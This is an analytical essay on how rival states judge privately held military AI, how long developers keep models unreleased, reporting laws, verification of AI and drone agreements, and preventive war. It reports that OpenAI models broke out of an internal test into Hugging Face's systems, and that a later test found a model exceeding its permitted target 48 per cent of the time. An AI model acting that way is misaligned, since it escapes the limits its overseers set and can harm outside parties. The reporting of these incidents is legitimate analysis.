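The strongest AI models belong to companies. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) noted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that most developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others can adapt, are outside government. A rival state therefore has to estimate both what a country's companies have and how much of it their government could put to military use. That government may also be unsure of both, whereas it usually knows what a new tank can do because its army tests the tank before rivals see it.

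Private development can make a rival overestimate a state's military AI as well as underestimate it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an American company has a model that would make a drone fleet much harder to stop. If one does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the government knows, and if it knows, a 40 per cent chance that the armed forces could get the model working in drones before a crisis ended. The chance of meeting such a fleet in that crisis is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. A rival that assumes the government has whatever its companies have would estimate 30 per cent, five times the actual chance. A rival that watches only the Pentagon might estimate close to zero.

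The developer may not know what its model can do either. Shoker and colleagues observe that new capabilities are often discovered only when testers probe a finished model. In *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues add that many tasks a model cannot do with a small amount of computing power become achievable with more. A company that has tested its model only with little computing power may therefore underestimate it.

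### How long the gap lasted in three cases

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company disclosed the model on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describing it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which had been released only days earlier. The model had settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked together to produce the proof.

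Before that day, outsiders had reason to think that OpenAI had a stronger model than the ones it sold. In February it had published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. But a rival could not have learned from those attempts how large the next step would be.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same model and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was still working to release the model responsibly. This was 39 days after training began and 28 days after the first announcement. The end of the gap is harder to date. OpenAI released a new flagship in November, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's "new frontier model", but outsiders cannot tell from a product name whether it is the model that wrote the proofs.

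On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and credited the results to an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. About a month later, in early September, it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all paying users within days (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

There were hints of a stronger model before August. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test that was supposed to stay inside OpenAI. One of them was "an even more capable pre-release model". Gizmodo asked how that model was related to Astra and got no reply. It also cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent part of that week in Washington demonstrating Astra to federal officials. If so, some of the US government saw Astra about a month before the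 public could use it, when a foreign government had only a blog post about the break-in to go on.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the shortest gap, at 13 days. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google announced the model on 28 October and opened it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders. Subscribers, developers and businesses got it on 10 November. The 13 days don't include the time Google had the model to itself before the announcement.

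All three gaps lasted weeks, which suggests that leading developers do not usually withhold a finished model for years. But the sample is biased because it includes only cases where the developer chose to announce a result or had to explain an accident, so it omits any model that a company has never mentioned.

### What a proof says about military strength

Mathematics is an unusually good way to demonstrate an AI system. Anyone with the training can check a proof without trusting the company that published it, and many of OpenAI's proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A proof shows that the system can solve the problem, but it doesn't show competitors how to train such a system. The Pentagon wanted to separate effect from method in this way for stealth aircraft in 1980, and OpenAI did so with almost no extra effort.

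According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also disclosed that it had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the 722 papers fall into 372 families of results. If each family came from one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. A reader who saw only the papers could easily have assumed a much higher rate. Military demonstrations almost never include a count of failures.

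Little of this applies on the battlefield. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has advanced most on problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong. A proof checker can correct a mathematics agent thousands of times a day, but there is no comparable way to check whether a planning model's plan would have won. Skill at geometry also does not help a drone's camera see through smoke.

Cyberattack is closer to mathematics than drone operations are, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails, and the attacker can try again. A jump in mathematical ability is therefore better evidence about a model's potential in cyber operations than about its use in drones, though it is indirect evidence for both. Direct tests of cyber ability are limited by their maximum scores. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so that test can no longer show how much better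 an unreleased model is.

Even a model with military uses has to reach people who can use it. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. He thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it.

### Why developers wait and why they announce

A company that holds back a model may simply be testing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Companies also hold back models for security, which is presumably why Google let defenders have Gemini 4 Carbon first, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same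 help. Cost is another reason. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) estimates that the text OpenAI's agents generated in their attempt on several famous problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which few customers would pay.

Competition gives companies reasons both to hide a model and to reveal it. Competitors can test and imitate a public model, but a company that stays silent wins no customers, investors or recruits, and somebody else may get there first. The Navier–Stokes proof is a good example. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem and made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the great prize problems. It set its internal model to work on all the open ones, and the agents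 had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried to release a version of their own results. Willison thinks that OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model.

OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. If that is right, only the existence of the result had leaked, not the method, and the rumour was enough to end the pair's lead within a week. Willison compares this with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that people who hear of an unpatched flaw can now set their agents to find it. Owners of secret military software should expect to lose their lead in the same way wherever rivals can search by machine and recognise success.

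The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said it was unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. A defence contractor that drafts designs with a commercial model runs a similar risk.

States and companies differ most in what they lose by revealing a capability. A state fears countermeasures, such as bunkers or better jammers, while a company mainly fears imitation, which doesn't make its own model work any less well. A company also loses sales each month it waits, and competitors may soon catch up. Axelrod and Iliev's formula favours early use in those conditions, and gaps of a few weeks are consistent with that.

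The formula also suggests an exception for models that a company uses only internally, to write code or design the next model. Each use barely shortens the model's useful life, so the threshold for using it falls close to zero, and the company can benefit from it every day without showing it to anyone. A state can do the same with planning tools, but not with drones that must fly within sight of the enemy. Commercial pressure should therefore bring most models to market, but outsiders may never see a developer's best one.

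In September, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, Constantin reports. The group warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. A week later, OpenAI released 722 papers from a private model, having drawn on the group's advice about how to publish.

### What developers must report

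Lawmakers wrote most reporting rules for products, so the rules treat unreleased models unevenly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to tell the US government about very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The table compares California's act, as enacted, with the European Union's AI Act and China's Interim Measures for generative AI services.

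| Rule | Main duty to report | Internal use | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (2025) | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Covered: large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, by default every three months | Risks from lawful activity of the federal government do not count |
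| European Union (2024) | Notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations | Largely outside, if the model serves only internal processes and does not affect outsiders' rights | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| China (2023) | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm, for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Outside, if the developer offers no service to the public in China | No specific exemption, but a system that the public cannot use is outside the rules anyway |

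California's law comes closest to covering a model that a company uses but does not sell. But the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the Pentagon, and they cover catastrophic risk rather than military value. A model that could plan air raids twice as fast might not appear in them. The European notice can arrive before release, because the two weeks start once the developer knows that training will pass the threshold. It gives Brussels much more information about the computing used to train a model than about what the model can do.

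These rules also don't directly help foreign governments, which see only what becomes public. Officials who receive a report still have to make sense of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues conclude that governments need better information from AI laboratories, much as Cold War governments needed nuclear scientists to explain the bomb. The comparison is apt, but many of those scientists worked for the state, while OpenAI also sells its technology and benefits when officials believe that it matters.

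### How armed forces get company models

Militaries get most of their access to private developers' systems through contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, where its staff could use Google's Gemini. A force without a contract can download an open model, as Russian drone developers have done, but that model will usually be weaker than the best private ones.

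A developer and the armed forces can still disagree about how a model may be used after they sign a contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the model is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks at almost the same time. Anthropic went to court in March.

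A foreign analyst could see this dispute as evidence that an American company could refuse its government, at least for a while and with some consequences. But the analyst could also note that the Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so the refusal reduced its access to one company's models, but not its access to models of similar quality. Anthropic's Claude was also already part of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and a ban could not remove it immediately.

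Chinese law gives companies less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so American analysts have grounds to assume that Beijing can get any model a Chinese company holds. The army would still have to connect the model to its own data and weapons, and persuade officers to rely on it.

### Could a company secretly hold a decisive weapon?

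For most kinds of warfare, it is implausible that a private developer already has a capability that could decide a war and that no government knows about. A company with superb drone software would still need thousands of drones, explosives, trained crews and somewhere to practise. It also could not be confident that its software worked without testing it against real jammers. Training a frontier model, meanwhile, requires data centres that satellites can see.

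Secrets also leak when the people who know them talk. Buckmaster and Alpöge's small project had no military value to attract spies, yet rumours of a breakthrough reached a competitor within 17 days. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of letting it slip in a given month, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If 20 people know, it is about 18 per cent. A small team could keep a secret for a few months with reasonable luck, but a programme big enough to build and field weapons probably could not.

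Cyber operations support the claim best because they need little besides the model. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems without soldiers, weapons or factories, though OpenAI had not meant them to leave the test. Once a company has a strong enough model, a team of 20 could use it to look for flaws in foreign software, and nobody watching chip imports or construction sites would notice.

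Still, deciding a war through cyberattacks would take much more than breaking into a company. An attacker who wanted to disable a country's air defences would need to know how those particular networks were built, reach many of them at once, and have forces ready to exploit the confusion before engineers restored the networks. Even Stuxnet disabled only some of one plant's centrifuges, and only temporarily. AI could make such attacks faster and more numerous, and a large enough simultaneous attack might do unprecedented damage. But a company could not rehearse such an attack on a foreign army's networks without risking discovery.

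A more modest version of the claim is credible. For some weeks or months, a developer could hold a cyber capability that would matter to any armed force, and its own government might not have assessed it. OpenAI's July accident is close to an example, since the public learned of an unreleased model's abilities only because something went wrong.

### Armed groups with commercial drones

Unlike the developers of stronger systems, armed groups use drones that anyone can buy. Their equipment is therefore rarely a surprise, but a state may badly misjudge how skilfully they will use it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to cartels joined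 Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, although the rise in attacks began before those reports.

Kempkey and colleagues stress that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far. Fighters learn in a war zone how to get past defences and fit drones into their existing tactics, which is hard to learn from a manual. Autonomy could make some of that skill unnecessary if a group could download software that finds its own targets. Kempkey and colleagues think AI will probably help such groups attempt more attacks and succeed more often, but they are less sure that the attacks will become much deadlier, because a group still has to obtain explosives and get them to the target.

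## What agreed verification could show

Rivals can learn more about each other by agreement than by spying if each is willing to give the other access to something it normally keeps secret, but states seldom do this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find arms races puzzling for the same reason that Fearon found war puzzling. Both sides could negotiate the outcome they expect without arming or fighting. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are difficult to accept because inspectors confirming that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

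### Enough to reassure, not enough to endanger

Monitoring under an agreement must detect violations often enough that cheating is not worth the risk, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating and still limited enough for the inspected state to allow safely.

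To test this on the two drone fleets, suppose the owner of the remote-controlled fleet promises its rival not to develop software for flying through jamming. As before, the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the software would raise the owner's chance of victory from 40 to 70 per cent. War is therefore worth 30 to the owner now and 60 with the software. Leaving out the discount on future gains, Coe and Vaynman's condition for the owner to keep its promise is

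[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that the owner finishes the software before the rival can react, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects unfinished work. *S* is the most that the deal can offer the owner beyond what war is worth to it, *G* is what the owner gains by having the software, and *k* is the cost of the work. In the example, *S* is 20, the combined cost of the war that the deal avoids, *G* is 60 − 30 = 30, and *k* is assumed to be 1. If the owner has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, monitoring needs to detect unfinished work only 14 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent chance, it needs to detect the work 40 per cent of the time, and at 70 per cent, every time.

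Now suppose the chance of finishing in time is 50 per cent and inspectors would detect unfinished work 80 per cent of the time. A deal that gives the owner 46 points and the rival 54 would keep the owner honest. But the rival can expect 50 from war, so it will attack if what the inspectors learn raises its chance of victory by more than four points. Counting the drones would reveal very little, but it would not detect the software. Reading all the drones' code would probably detect it, but might show the rival how to jam the radio links, which could easily add more than four points to its chance of victory.

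Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some level of monitoring would make a deal possible however tempting the weapon was. This result depends on the rival learning of a violation almost at once. Inspectors could manage that with a battleship, which takes years to build, but engineers could update a whole drone fleet overnight.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow construction in open shipyards. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production and only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed its shortages. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen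 to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know.

The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how better-designed inspections can make a deal possible. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, it asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but judged the risk acceptable.

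*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another instrument from the same treaty. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The two drone fleets also look identical from outside, but software emits nothing comparable for an inspector to measure.

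In Coe and Vaynman's third case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that keeps inspectors out of an AI data centre could likewise be protecting something unrelated to the agreement.

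### Three inspections or seven

States decide how much monitoring is enough partly on political grounds. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from a distance, but seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. So the negotiators argued about how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. The United States suggested 20 in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev offered two or three and, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, often said that more than three would amount to spying.

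Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. If the instruments recorded 100 doubtful tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 7 per cent chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve their chances, but no calculation of this kind could show that seven inspections were safe and three were not.

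Domestic politics helped to fix the numbers. James Goodby worked on the talks for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, he agrees with Kennedy that the Senate would never have approved two or three inspections after Washington had asked for 20. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. A US negotiator had discussed numbers informally with a Soviet official, without an interpreter, and the two sides later disagreed about whether he had said two to four or eight to ten. In January 1963, the Americans and British tried to discuss how inspections would work, because better inspections might have allowed fewer of them, but the Soviets would discuss only the number.

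A compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty either. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that banned tests too small to detect, and in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The three governments then banned tests everywhere except underground, which removed the need for inspections.

### A warning system for large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses this history to examine a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each could still train any AI model it liked, but it would have to warn the other before its largest training runs. The agreement would work as follows:

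1. The parties choose a threshold, which is a quantity of computation on specified types of chip. They must declare any training run above it in advance and let the other side monitor it.
2. National laws require AI laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records of chip use that would show any tampering.
3. A technical secretariat, which the two governments run jointly, receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
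4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for managed access, a visit with limits that protect unrelated secrets.
5. The parties decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what will happen after one.

The secretariat can use chip records to calculate the most computation a site could have done. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so completing a run at the threshold in that time would take about 29,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months. If the secretariat knows how many chips a site has and can account for most of their time, it can rule out a large undeclared run there.

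The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, has scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements. Its measures include how deep inspectors' access goes, whether the inspectors are independent of the parties, and whether inspections are automatic or only on request. Daley's design is mixed by these standards. The secretariat would receive records routinely, but visits would depend on a request, and the two rivals would control the secretariat.

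The design also assumes that both governments would rather have warning of the other's progress than keep their own progress secret. This is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would gain more from surprise and would have little reason to join. Daley does not claim to know whether a lead could become permanent.

### Three warnings that reinforce one another

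Daley's first warning is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applied to data centres. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites are used for military work. The problem is worse because the same chips serve so many civilian and military users, as Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of technologies would suggest.

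His second warning is that better monitoring technology can make the trade-off worse, a general point Vaynman made earlier in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). AI can help find a prohibited run in a mass of records, but it can also work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images, hiring and publications. A state that hands over data also has to consider what a rival's future AI might infer from it.

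The third warning is that governments decide politically what counts as adequate verification. During the test-ban debate, scientists found that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley expects the same argument over the size of undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect.

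The three problems can form a loop. A government that fears spying limits the data it will share. Its rival is then less sure it is complying, and opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up the loop because it makes shared data more revealing and evasion easier to imagine.

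Daley's argument convincingly explains how talks could fail, but nobody has yet held such talks, and the missile treaty shows that governments can escape the loop. Washington responded to the fear of spying by asking for less access and accepting more uncertainty. Daley's main proposals would make that easier. He wants cooperative monitoring to reveal only whether a state is complying, in a way that the inspected state can check for itself, and independent experts to test alleged loopholes before opponents can use them to block a treaty. He accepts that these measures would slow the loop but not break it.

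### What computing records cannot show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into two parts. Monitors must confirm that developers accurately described their declared uses of computing, and that nobody made large undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could occur during spare time in known data centres or in data centres that nobody has declared. Technical devices help most with known sites. To find hidden ones, governments would depend more on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but how well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

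Even complete records of large training runs would measure AI capability only indirectly. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year. After three years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that once needed 10²⁶, and would not have to declare the run because it would fall below the threshold. The parties could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more developers. If several firms or countries share a run, the secretariat has to recognise the parts as one project before it can add up their computation.

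A finished model can also become more capable without further training. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities when they use more computation to answer a question. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is an extreme case. A record of the training run would not have shown how the company would later use the model.

Military adaptation is the largest gap in verification for a rival worried about drones. A state could honestly declare a training run, then train the finished model further on battlefield images using comparatively little computing power. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The small network that Russia's V2U drones reportedly run is far below that scale. Compute monitoring could therefore show a rival that a powerful general model, which matters for planning and cyber operations,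 was on the way, but not which of the two drone fleets the rival was facing.

### Confirming a fact without exposing the model

Technology may solve part of the access problem by letting a developer prove one agreed fact about a model while keeping the model secret. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer that hands over a hash today can therefore prove next year that it has not altered the file.

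*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how a state could let a rival test its AI model without seeing it. While the model trains, the developer gives the rival hashes of its data and computations. Later it takes the originals to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. A computer there confirms that the files match the hashes, runs an agreed test, and reports only the result. The rival can keep parts of the test secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for the exact questions.

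Another method is confidential computing, which some recent AI chips already support. A protected area of the chip runs a program on data that the machine's owner cannot read, then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran. The attestation's value depends on how far both sides trust the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace much of that trust with mathematics. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that they let somebody check a claim about hidden data while learning nothing else about the data. These proofs are not yet practical for large AI systems. Until they are, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating computations and physically guarding the equipment.

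Checkers would need to repeat only a sample of a data centre's computations. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner keeps the original data, and the other side can demand a check of any part of it. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data there is (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96). Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would reveal nothing about undeclared data centres.

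Checking a training run is harder than checking most computations. Two honest runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points produce different models, so a checker cannot train the model again and compare the results (*SciCheck*, 2026). *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes how Gensyn, the company that released the model Open-1B, avoided this problem by fixing the order of every operation that normally varies. Anyone can replay a single step of the training on ordinary hardware and compare it with the published record. But Gensyn published all the training data and every intermediate version of the model, which a military developer would refuse to do.

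*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick checks of a model's behaviour with occasional replays of its training. The method can also confirm whether a developer used a particular piece of data. Liu and Sharma tested it on small language models, with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They designed it to help researchers trust one another's results, and a hostile government with a large budget would be a much harder test.

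Trials of secure evaluation are more advanced. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small experiment that the non-profit OpenMined ran on Nvidia H100 chips with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. They used an openly available model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model close to the frontier. The developer could not see the test questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's inner workings. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the unpublished questions came from the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

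The newer trial is better evidence because both sides had real secrets to protect. But they were cooperating, and they were checking how one known model answered a set of questions. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that more research is needed before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on confidential computing to prove what work an AI chip has done. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most technical methods until engineers have developed and tested those methods much further.

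### What inspecting a drone would prove

An agreement on autonomous weapons would have to cover what drones do in flight, so inspectors would need access to the weapons. The table lists what each kind of evidence could show.

| What inspectors examine | What they could establish | How long the finding lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, sensors and radio | Whether a pilot could control the drone, and what it can detect | Until someone changes the parts |
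| Onboard computer | The most demanding software that the drone could run | Until someone replaces it |
| Code | How the drone should behave in situations that inspectors can analyse | Until the next update |
| A flight with the radio link off | Whether the drone can continue without a pilot in those conditions | Until the next update |
| Mission logs | What the drone did on past flights, if the logs are complete and genuine | Permanently, but only for those flights |

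Sampling would make it practical to inspect a large fleet. If 100 of a thousand drones carried prohibited software, inspectors who checked 20 at random would find at least one about 88 per cent of the time. The result would be strong evidence about the fleet that day but weak evidence a week later, because the owner could have changed the software on all thousand by then.

Attestation could make the finding last longer. Each drone could calculate a hash of its own software before a flight, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of the version they had approved. Both sides would have to trust the part of the drone that calculated the hash. A government might accept such a check during peacetime exercises, but it seems very unlikely to let an enemy check its drones during a war, when the rule would matter most.

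The parties could instead limit hardware, which takes longer to change. For example, they might require every armed drone to carry a working radio receiver. Inspectors could check that quickly without reading any code, as Ukrainian specialists did with the V2U. But an autonomous drone can carry a receiver too, so finding one shows only that a person could take control. A limit on processors would be stricter, but Russian guidance systems already run on cheap hobbyist computers, so the limit would have to be so low that it would rule out many harmless uses.

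Even full access to the code would leave doubt about how a drone would behave in combat. Fujimoto and Benz point out that research on how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. Testing is the alternative, but Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares its difficulty to that of detecting malicious software that stays inactive until it reaches its real target. An inspector can report what a system did in a test and how closely the test resembled war, but cannot guarantee how the system will behave in every future situation.

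### Notifications, shared tests and incident channels

States that cannot agree on limits can still try to avoid misunderstandings. Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without requiring either side to give up weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI because governments are still deciding what they want from the technology. They think these measures could help in the meantime.

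A state can notify its rival of an exercise or a test before it happens. Suppose the owner of the autonomous fleet tells its rival that 200 drones will fly near the border for three days. If 200 drones appear on schedule and then leave, the rival has less reason to mistake the exercise for an attack. The owner still keeps secret how well the drones would fly through jamming. But a state planning an attack could also announce an exercise, so a cautious rival would keep watching.

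States could also agree on how to test military AI without sharing every result. For example, they might agree on how many decoys and civilian vehicles a test should include, so that both sides interpret a score in the same way. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. Its members spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their work shows that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, though military AI will keep changing if such work takes two decades again.

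An incident channel is a direct line between governments for explaining accidents. If a drone loses contact with its operator and strikes something across a border, the government that owns it could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack and offer the drone's logs as evidence. The other government may suspect a lie, for the reasons Fearon gave, and the logs may be incomplete or too secret to share. The channel is still useful if both governments want to avoid a war, because it gives the one that was hit a reason to investigate before it retaliates.

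### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In October 2026 a Peruvian diplomat, Elmer Schialer, proposed that the parties negotiate a treaty and complete a draft by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026) also reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject that month.

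The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might impose no legal obligations, according to The Guardian's reporting, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). That account blames Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States.

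The decision gives governments a forum where they could agree on definitions, exchange test practices or write rules. It does not ban or limit any weapon, and it gives nobody the right to inspect a drone or see its code. A state with a hidden autonomous fleet has no new duty to declare it, and because the text needs consensus, any one of the 128 parties can block a rule that would create one.

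## How hidden arming can lead to preventive attack

No treaty obliges a state to declare an autonomous fleet, so its rivals have to guess whether one exists. Fearon's bargaining argument assumes this kind of uncertainty without explaining where it comes from. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states can create it themselves. In its models, two states begin with no secrets. Each decides how much to invest in its military, then they bargain, and if the bargaining fails they fight with what they have bought. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

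The drone fleet example shows why neither side can stay predictable. As before, the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the software raises the owner's chance of victory from 40 to 70 per cent. Suppose the owner can secretly buy the software for 5, and the rival then makes one final offer. If the rival were certain that the owner had bought the software, it would offer 60, the value of war to the owner. But the owner could then skip the software, accept the same 60 and save 5. If the rival were certain that the owner had not bought the software, it would offer only 30. The owner would then do better to buy the software, refuse the offer and fight, which is worth 55 after paying for the software.

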